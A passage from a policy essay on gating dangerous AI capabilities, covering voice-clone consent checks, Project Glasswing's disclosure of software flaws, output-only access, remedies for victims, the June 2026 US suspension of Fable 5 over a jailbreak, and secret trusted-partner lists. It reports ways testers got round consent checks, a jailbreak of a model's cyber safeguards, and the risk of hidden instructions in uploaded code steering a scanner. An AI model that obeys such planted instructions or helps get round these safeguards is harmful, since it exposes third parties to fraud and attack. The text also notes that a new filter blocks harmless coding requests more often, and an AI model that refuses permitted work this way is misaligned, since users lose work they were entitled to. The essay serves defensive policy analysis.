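| Preparation delay | No, but someone must know who can fix the weakness | Software makers and system owners |
| Output-only access | No | The provider |
| Takedown | Usually not; the victim comes forward later | The victim and the platform |
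| Tracing | No | The provider and the police |
| Liability and compensation | No, but the victim must later show who is responsible | The victim and the courts |

### Asking the person whose voice it is

Cloning a voice requires a recording of it, so the provider can always compare that recording with the voice of the person giving consent. The American organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning products in March 2025 and summarised the results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked users to tick a box saying they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar statement, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The testers used publicly accessible audio, so anyone who has posted a video of themselves speaking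 could be a victim.

The other two services required a recording. Resemble AI required the user to record the voice live, but the testers got around this by playing an existing clip from a computer. Descript required the user to record a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami described as "somewhat effective" because the statement is difficult to fake without a clone from another service.

A tick-box stops only users who are unwilling to lie, and the person being imitated is never told. Resemble AI's check established only that a microphone was picking up sound, which could come from a loudspeaker as well as a person. Descript's check was better because it required a statement agreeing to a voice clone, which a politician's old interviews are unlikely to include. However, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo were free at the time, so a determined user could have cloned the voice on one of them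 and used the clone to read Descript's statement.

A stronger check would require the speaker to read a sentence chosen at that moment, give her only a few seconds to start, and compare her voice with the uploaded sample. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish voice-cloning system, describes a live reading and a speaker match for the system's "professional" clones. For "instant" clones, the user only has to state that the speaker has agreed, and the developers acknowledge that this is the only safeguard against misuse. A fraudster who needs one short phone message has little reason to choose the professional version, so the stricter check may miss the people it is most needed to stop.

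The check also collects biometric data from someone who may never have heard of the company. Alania-2's developers ask for separate consent to the voice comparison, don't store the voice pattern it uses, and delete uploaded recordings seven days after training. A provider that wants strangers to cooperate with its checks should adopt similar limits.

No comparable test of several services seems to have appeared since 2025, so it is hard to know how many have improved.

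### What a live voice check leaves open

A matching voice shows that the speaker was present, but she may not have understood what she was agreeing to. A fraudster could phone an elderly man, claim to be from his bank, and ask him to read out a few random words "for security". The sentence the speaker reads aloud should therefore state the consent itself, such as "I agree that this company may copy my voice for Daniel Reed to use", followed by random words so that an old recording won't pass.

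Consent to one use doesn't cover every other use. For example, an actress may be happy for a publisher to use her cloned voice in one audiobook but horrified to hear it in a political advertisement. The provider could record which uses she accepted and let her withdraw consent without going through the requester.

Some honest people can't pass a check that requires a live reading. For example, a woman who has lost her speech to motor neurone disease may want to clone her voice from old family videos. She needs another route, such as an identity check and a video call with a reviewer. This is slower, but few people will need it.

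Photographs are harder because one picture can contain a dozen people. A provider can't reasonably require a live selfie from every wedding guest before a user brightens the background. It could require one from a recognisable person before putting them into a realistic new scene, and refuse sexual edits of real people altogether, since the Grok case showed how easily users can ignore the wishes of the person in the picture. A live selfie can confirm that an adult is the person shown, but if the person is a child, the provider should refuse the edit even when the selfie matches.

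### Giving defenders a head start

Nobody can ask the future victims of a software flaw for consent, but a provider can protect them by reaching the people who can fix the flaw and giving them time to do so before attackers get a similar tool.

Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that could use the model to search their own and open-source software for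 flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Starting with the largest software makers was reasonable, because a fix from Microsoft protects many people who have never heard of the flaw. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that many other AI companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

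### How many flaws got fixed

Anthropic said in October that the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater.

Fixes are harder to count. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public figures don't include fixes made when companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find flaws in their own products and quietly patch them. A few partners have published their own results. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

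The open-source figures are public. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces them as of May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

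Over 23 weeks, the share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. Maintainers received about 149 reports a week and released about 23 fixes. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if the reports stopped.

The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a genuine flaw isn't worth fixing, and many of the reports are recent.

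VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. In September the ledger count was 202 and the wider count was 421, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The wider count has since risen by 208 and the ledger count by 15, which suggests that the ledger is a poor guide to how fast maintainers are working.

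VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. In at least 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Duplicates waste effort, and they are also worrying because an attacker may be able to find a flaw that another researcher can find.

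VulnCheck has found attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. The danger may have been exaggerated, as its researcher infers, but we would also expect few attacks if the defenders' head start worked, so we can't tell from this count which explanation is right.

### Time is only useful if somebody can use it

A month into the project, Anthropic said finding flaws was no longer the hard part. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks and says some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Many of them are volunteers. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Users of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a less capable model that was already on sale.

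Maintainers are third parties too, and a badly run head start can harm them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. The other six were minor. Cornelißen adds that since late October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can now read about those flaws at the same time as the maintainers. A preparation delay depends on keeping flaws secret, and overworked volunteers may not be able to do that.

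Anthropic's scanner now scans only projects that sign up, so maintainers can choose whether to receive its reports. The company has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security work. The credits pay for more AI use, but a volunteer with a full-time job may have more need of a paid colleague.

A patch protects nobody until people install it. The industry convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. A provider planning a preparation delay should measure how many systems have installed the fix, because counting the flaws found would make the programme look successful even if hospitals were still running the old software.

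### The government's 30 days

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks AI developers to give the US government access to certain models up to 30 days before their release to "other trusted partners", according to R&D World (2026). Developers can decline. A classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models qualify, so a tool that is dangerous only because it clones voices wouldn't qualify.

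The window could protect people nobody has identified, but only if officials act on what they learn. If they find that a model can break into a common type of water-treatment controller, they can warn the manufacturer and perhaps get an emergency fix out. Writing only a classified assessment would leave the water companies no better prepared after 30 days. The window also comes before release to trusted partners, many of whom are defenders, so it shortens their head start unless the developer also postpones the public release.

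Thirty days is long enough for some urgent repairs but far too short to clear a backlog like the open-source one. A 90-day review, though, would often still be going when the lab's next model was ready. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's major releases at 49 days in 2026.

### Keeping a method secret

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods.

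A maintainer can fix an ordinary bug by correcting a few lines and sending out an update, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everybody who uses the method has to replace it. Replacements already exist in the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to these standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

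Potential victims include almost anyone who sends private information online, so the companies couldn't warn them one by one. A public warning without the method was a sensible compromise because it gave banks and hospitals a reason to act quickly, and gave attackers much less useful information than a full paper would have.

Withholding the details still has drawbacks. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, so a hospital with fifty systems to replace can't tell which to replace first. Hostile governments also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and they set no date for publishing the details. No delay can protect information that an attacker has already copied in encrypted form and kept. An attacker who learns the method in 2028 can read medical records he stole in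 2026, even if the hospital changed its encryption in between.

### Giving people the result without the model

A hospital may be able to repair its software without directing an AI model that can attack software. Under output-only access, the user receives a particular product, such as a patch or a security alert, and can't give the model other instructions.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes two ways to use the model. Security companies can build Mythos 5 into their own products, where it runs in the background on a defined task. Business customers can have it scan their code through Claude Security. The scan returns each flaw with a category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix, which a person has to approve. Customers who want help applying the fix get it from the ordinary models they already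 have.

Giving customers a tool with no free-text prompt protects third parties without anyone having to know who they are. It also depends less on the user's honesty than a signed promise does, because a dishonest customer has nowhere to type a request for an attack. Each defender therefore needs less vetting, so the provider can serve many more of them.

The output can still be dangerous, because a list of flaws that helps a defender repair a program also helps an attacker exploit it. Anthropic says that the product scans code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a private folder and ask for a scan. The provider could compare uploaded code with well-known public projects and, when it finds a serious new flaw in one, tell the maintainers before the customer. The provider also has to make sure that instructions hidden in the uploaded code can't steer the model.

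Many people who apply for a powerful tool would be satisfied with its results, and a provider should offer them those first. Output-only access doesn't suit everyone, though. A penetration tester, for example, has to try unexpected things, which she can't do with a fixed set of results.

Limiting what users can enter can also protect people whose voices are cloned. A satnav company could license an actor's cloned voice to read out directions. If drivers can choose a destination but can't type their own sentences, they can't use his voice to fake a confession to a crime.

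### Helping victims afterwards

A victim of a fake intimate image usually wants it removed. The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This doesn't require anyone to identify victims in advance, but a victim has to know the image exists before she can ask for its removal. By then it may have spread through her school, and the platform can't delete copies saved on people's phones.

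Platforms can also look for fakes themselves. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that YouTube now uses voices as well as faces to find deepfakes of its creators. Detection needs a known face or voice for comparison, so it is more useful to someone with a channel than to a schoolgirl who has never posted a video. Ordinary people could register too, but they would have to give the platform their biometric data.

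Tracing can identify who made a fake recording. In testimony to the US Senate, Consumer Reports (2025) listed collecting customers' identifying details among the basic precautions that many voice-cloning services had neglected. Those details don't help a victim who can't tell which service made the recording. An invisible watermark could link the recording to the customer's details in the company's database. Alania-2's developers keep each user's statement of consent with the cloned voice but don't yet watermark the audio, so a victim might have no way to find that record. A service without watermarks could instead keep a digital fingerprint of everything it generates and search for a match when the police ask.

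A victim who learns who harmed her may find that he can't pay. If a 15-year-old fakes a recording that gets his teacher fired, he is responsible but has no money. Whether the provider should pay instead depends partly on what it could have done to prevent the harm. The case for making it pay is strong if it skipped a thirty-second consent check. Consumer Reports argues that products with so few safeguards may already break consumer protection law. The provider is much less to blame if the boy needed considerable ingenuity to get past a careful check.

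Lawmakers could make providers pay for harm even when they weren't careless. Any victim who could identify the provider could then claim compensation from it, and providers would have a reason to look for better safeguards than the law requires. They would also have a reason to refuse many harmless requests and raise their prices, so this rule makes more sense for tools that clone real people's voices than for general assistants.

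If an attack on shared software costs 10,000 patients $200 each, the total loss is $2 million, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer to recover $200. A group claim would help if they could find the attacker or a careless provider. If they couldn't, a fund that providers pay into could compensate them.

### When the gate leaves other people exposed

A waiting period can also harm people who never asked for access, because attackers don't wait while a provider reviews applications. If a hospital's security team waits three weeks for a tool that would have found a serious flaw, and an intruder finds the flaw in the second week, the gate has contributed to harming the patients.

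Suppose 5,000 organisations apply for a defensive tool. Each day without it, each organisation has a one in 10,000 chance of suffering an attack that the tool would have prevented, and each attack does $1 million of damage to its patients or customers. The wait costs those people $500,000 a day on average. If vetting keeps out 20 attackers who would each have done $500,000 of damage, it prevents $10 million of damage. The gate then protects third parties on balance only if the wait is shorter than 20 days. A 14-day wait leaves them $3 million better off, and a 30-day wait leaves them $5 million worse off. These figures exclude the time the applicants themselves lose.

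The provider can improve the result by first clearing the organisations that account for the most expected damage. If 500 of the organisations account for half the expected damage and the provider clears them in two days, the others could wait 38 days before the gate did more harm than good. A first-come, first-served queue takes no account of the people who depend on the applicants, though it seems fair to the applicants themselves.

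An access gate can leave out most of the defenders who need the tools behind it. In June, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members. Even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000, the project included one in a thousand of them. Those left out still benefited from the members' fixes, and publicly available models could find many flaws for them. But a patch to Firefox doesn't fix flaws in the billing software that a small company writes for itself.

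This doesn't mean Anthropic should have released the model to everyone in April. The company said then that it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and attackers can often exploit a flaw faster than a volunteer can repair it. The argument is strongest against a queue that moves slowly only because the provider hasn't hired enough reviewers.

Emergencies need a separate route to access. A hospital under cyberattack can't wait even two days for the Cyber Verification Program. A provider could phone the hospital on its published number, grant access for 72 hours for that incident only, and complete the full review afterwards. Because an attacker might pretend to be the hospital, the provider should make the call itself and limit the tool to analysing the attack and fixing the vulnerability it exploited.

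### Who can speak for people who aren't there

The people a future attack will harm can't help design an access gate, because nobody knows yet who they are. Someone else has to represent them, and each of the obvious candidates has their own interests.

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government before announcing the cryptographic weaknesses. Governments are meant to represent the public, but American officials don't answer to people in other countries who rely on the same cryptography, such as a patient in Nairobi. The National Security Agency, which urged the switch to the new standards, also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so it may sometimes benefit from a weakness that endangers everyone else.

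Large software companies know where the dangers are, and safe products are good for business. They may still prefer to fix a flaw quietly when their customers would want to know it had exposed them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing. That could reduce any one company's influence, but a board of software makers and officials could still overlook people who did not ask for access, such as patients.

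People who work with victims would notice risks that the designers might miss. Suppose a voice-cloning service sends its consent request to the speaker's phone. Someone who supports victims of domestic abuse would point out that a controlling partner may know the speaker's passcode and approve the request himself. The support worker might suggest a live reading instead, and a cooling-off period of a few days in which the speaker could cancel from a different device.

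The provider should also invite people who would suffer if defenders had to wait. A security manager from a small hospital could explain that she is the only person on her team and can't spend two days filling in forms. If the only outside adviser worries about misuse, the provider will hear many arguments for a stricter gate and very few for a faster one.

Advisers need enough information to be useful. The provider should show them the draft rules, the expected waiting time and its estimates of the harm on both sides before it decides, and answer their objections in writing. It doesn't need to show them how to exploit an unfixed flaw, since a hospital manager, for example, can judge whether a three-week wait is dangerous without knowing how the attack works.

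## Deciding who runs the gate and when it should end

Advisers can improve a gate, but AI companies usually decide who gets through it and when to remove it. In June 2026, however, the US government restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing its rules or setting an end date.

### Companies, governments and independent bodies

| Gatekeeper | What it knows | Who can hold it to account | What may bias it |
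|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | How the model behaves and what each user does with it | Customers, shareholders, regulators and courts | Income from each customer it admits; fear of scandal |
| A government | Intelligence about hostile states and criminal groups | Voters, legislators and courts, if they can find out what it decided | Fear of blame for an attack; favours and grudges |
| An independent body | Whatever the company and the government let it see | Depends on who set it up | Reliance on others for money and access |

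A company can spot misuse quickly and change a filter within hours, but it doesn't have the intelligence that a government collects. Before June, Anthropic gave US officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and they approved it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked. Each addition may have looked sensible to Anthropic, which also had a commercial reason to grant access.

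Officials have the opposite bias. The press will blame them if someone robs a bank with a tool they approved, but hardly anyone will notice if a robbery succeeds because they kept a defensive tool from the bank. So they are likely to be too strict, even when they have no grudge against the company.

Independent bodies avoid some of these pressures but have less information. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't sell models, so it has no sales to lose by reporting a fault. But it can only test what it receives. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wants to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first. A private auditor who hopes to keep a company as a client, however, has a reason to judge it leniently. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

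It makes sense to divide the work. Lawmakers can decide which capabilities need a gate, since they answer both to the people who get access and to those who don't. The company can run the gate from day to day, and the government can warn it about particular applicants. An independent body can hear appeals and check the results.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few vetted organisations could use it.

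Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

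The order followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

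Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. He denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government, Tom's Hardware reports.

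Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic may have been slow to fix something it considered harmless.

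More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. They also complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Many of them probably wanted the models for their own work, but they also knew what attackers could already do. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led the letter, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He said the risks he found were already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

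Some critics doubted that security was the real reason for the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. That doesn't prove the order was a reprisal, but the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders couldn't rule it out.

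The legal basis was uncertain too. The Commerce Department often sends private letters requiring a licence for sales to particular foreign customers, but Just Security calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Export specialists told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how nearly everyone uses these models.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July after 19 days offline.

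In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic had tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker models found all of them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

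If those tests are right, attackers could get nearly everything the fix blocked elsewhere, and millions of people lost the model for 19 days. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although Stamos independently reached a similar view. The government may have worried that the jailbreak would lead to worse ones, or it may have had intelligence it couldn't share. Outsiders can't properly weigh those possibilities without knowing its reasons.

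OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing to a request, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this a short-term step and objects to making it "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July. OpenAI's customers had a shorter and more orderly wait than Anthropic's, though no more influence over it.

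### The trusted-partner list

The term "trusted partners" comes from the executive order of 2 June, which also created the voluntary 30-day government review. Scientific American reports that the order asks companies to work with the administration to choose partners who will get new models early, partly to strengthen cybersecurity.

It soon became unclear whether the government or the companies were deciding which organisations got access. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government was deciding this for the latest models. One source said programmes like Project Glasswing would need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

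The administration finished its review framework in August but showed it only to selected companies. According to people briefed on it, the framework left unclear which partners would get early access and whether foreign governments could qualify (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the whitelist as highly sought after and poorly understood outside the administration. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nothing published since appears to settle who is on the list, how to join it or how to challenge a refusal.

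A water company that wants early access therefore doesn't know whether to write to Anthropic, OpenAI or the White House. It may conclude that it should hire a lobbyist, which a small town's utility, unlike a large company, can't afford.

### What a fair procedure would include

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked 12 questions that cover much of what such a process would need. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capabilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access and on what criteria. A gatekeeper should be able to answer most of these questions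 before it acts.

A gate first needs published criteria for which models it covers. The August framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly, so a developer can't tell whether its next model qualifies. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It could still publish the kinds of task it tests and the score that triggers a review.

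Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting criteria for how seriously to take a jailbreak, which is one part of the problem. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. The June jailbreak would score low on the first test if Anthropic's findings are right. But these companies would be affected by the result, so somebody else should decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

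A gatekeeper should also give a usable reason for each refusal. If the reason depends on secret intelligence, the gatekeeper can give the applicant a summary and show the evidence to a judge with security clearance.

Deadlines should bind the gatekeeper as well as the applicant. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond in June, but the government set itself no deadline for justifying or ending the order. An official who learns that a model is helping someone attack a power grid shouldn't have to wait for a hearing before acting, but the law could make an emergency order lapse after 14 days unless the official defends it before a judge. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to defend the order by 26 June, five days before Fable 5 returned.

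Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the first decision and has the power to reverse it. Most appeals will come from applicants who think a refusal was wrong, but other people should also be able to challenge approvals. For example, a hospital that finds an approved tester has been probing its network without permission should have somewhere to complain and a right to an answer.

An outside auditor should check a random sample of access decisions. If she examines 300 refusals and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all refusals are mistaken. She should also sample approvals and check whether small firms are refused more often than large ones that sent similar evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors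 by 31 December. Those audits may need to be extended to access decisions, since an auditor could approve a company's safety controls without looking at whom it turned away.

### Whether gates concentrate power

Whoever runs a gate decides which organisations get a powerful tool first. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the president has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. The June executive order stated that it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. The Center imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election.

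AI companies have a similar power over other businesses. If Anthropic gives its best model to a large security firm and makes a start-up wait, the large firm may find flaws that the start-up can't and win the start-up's customers. Applying also takes up a smaller share of a large firm's revenue. If an application takes 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, the $4,000 cost is 2% of revenue for a two-person firm that earns $200,000, but trivial for a firm that earns a billion dollars.

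More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). They argue that keeping it secret entrenches the biggest labs, which have seen the rules, while smaller and open-source developers mostly have to guess at them.

Defenders of gates can reply that removing the gates wouldn't spread power evenly, because criminal gangs and hostile governments would also get the tools and might gain more from them than a small business would. Much of the concentration also comes from the enormous cost of building these models, which would leave a few companies in charge even without gates. The August framework reportedly excludes open models and doesn't restrict them after release, so small developers can still publish their work.

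This is a good argument for having some gates, but it doesn't justify a secret list. The Center for American Progress itself thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, provided the law requires disclosure and lets the courts, and perhaps Congress, overturn the decision. That seems about right, because it keeps the power to act in an emergency while making that power much harder to use against a political opponent.

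Gatekeepers can also limit what early members gain by restricting how they use the model. If a bank may use a new model only to find flaws in its own systems, its depositors are safer and its rivals lose little. Unrestricted use would also give the bank a month's head start in writing software and analysing markets, which is unrelated to the gate's purpose.

### When an ungated model catches up

A gate stops protecting people from determined attackers once those attackers can do the same thing with a model outside the gate. This had arguably happened in June for the task in Amazon's report. The models that found the same flaws included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI. That week Danny Jenkins, the head of a security company, also told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a Claude model less powerful than Fable to take over a machine with ransomware. A gatekeeper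 therefore has to compare models on the particular task it is restricting, even if the weaker models can't match Mythos 5 at everything.

Open-weight models have been catching up quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If the longer gap applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would have appeared in October or November. A provider should test the open-weight models itself to find out whether one did, because this is only an estimate.

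The gap can also be shorter than the estimates suggest. CNBC reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 38 days after Fable 5's release. But general benchmarks are a poor guide to danger, because a model can write excellent reports and still be bad at breaking into a network.

A temporary gate can still be worth having. Suppose one prevents $1.5 million of damage a month and costs honest users $500,000 a month in delays and paperwork. If an open-weight model catches up after six months, the gate has prevented $9 million of damage at a cost of $3 million, a net benefit of $6 million. If the model catches up after three months, the net benefit is $3 million. But if it catches up after six months and the provider keeps the gate for two years, the cost rises to $12 million while the damage prevented stays at $9 million, a net loss of $3 million.

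Some of the benefit lasts after the other model catches up. If a maintainer fixes a flaw during the first six months, attackers can't exploit it afterward, at least on systems that have installed the fix. If such fixes prevent another $4 million of damage later, the six-month gate is worth $10 million. This lasting benefit is the best reason to use a gate that everybody knows will be temporary, but it depends on defenders using the time.

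Free models may also catch up with only some of the gated model's abilities. A free model might confirm that a flaw is real but fail to combine several flaws into an attack. The provider could then open the first task to everyone and keep checking people who want help with the second. Running a powerful open-weight model also takes expensive hardware, which will deter some attackers for a while.

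The lag matters less for gates that don't depend on stopping determined people, such as a delay before voice cloning or an age check on a popular companion app. A company that makes DNA to order can also keep checking its customers however good free biology models become, because those models can't supply physical DNA.

Once attackers do have an equivalent tool, a gate on cyber models mostly slows down the defenders, so the provider should open it quickly.

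### Measuring whether the gate works

A provider needs to start measuring before it introduces a gate, or it will have nothing to compare the results with.

| Measure | Before the gate starts | While it is in place | A reason to loosen or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Try the best ungated models on the restricted tasks | Repeat every month | They can do most of the tasks at a similar cost |
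| Misuse | Count known incidents involving the tool and similar tools | Keep counting both | Total harm is no lower than expected |
| Burden | Record how long legitimate work takes | Track typical and longest waits, and how many people give up | Waits leave important systems exposed |
| Mistakes | Try the check on people already known to be honest | Track successful appeals and the auditor's findings | Mistakes stay common after repairs |

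The misuse figures are the easiest to misread, because attackers may respond to a gate by switching tools. Suppose investigators find 100 attacks made with a provider's tool in the six months before a gate, and 100 made with similar ungated tools. In the six months after, they find 130 and 160 respectively. The provider might argue that the gate prevented 30 attacks, because attacks with its own tool would otherwise also have risen to 160. But without the gate, both figures might have risen to 145, in which case the gate prevented no attacks and only moved 15 to ungated tools.

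Switching to other tools is hard to detect because attackers don't answer surveys honestly. A provider can ask people who abandoned their applications what they used instead, which at least shows how easily honest users found a substitute. It can also ask the firms that investigate break-ins which tools the attackers used, and watch for a jump in downloads of open-weight models with their safeguards removed, though such jumps have other causes.

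The most useful test of whether a gate still works may be to hire a few skilled people and refuse them access. The provider gives them restricted tasks on a closed test network and times how long they take using any other tools they can find. If most of them succeed in an afternoon with a free model, determined attackers probably can too. If they need three weeks and $50,000 of rented hardware, the gate is still a serious obstacle. For biology, the testers should stop well short of producing a dangerous design, and experts can judge how close they came.

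The provider should publish most of the results. It can leave out which free model did best at a harmful task, because naming it would save attackers some time.

### Setting an expiry date

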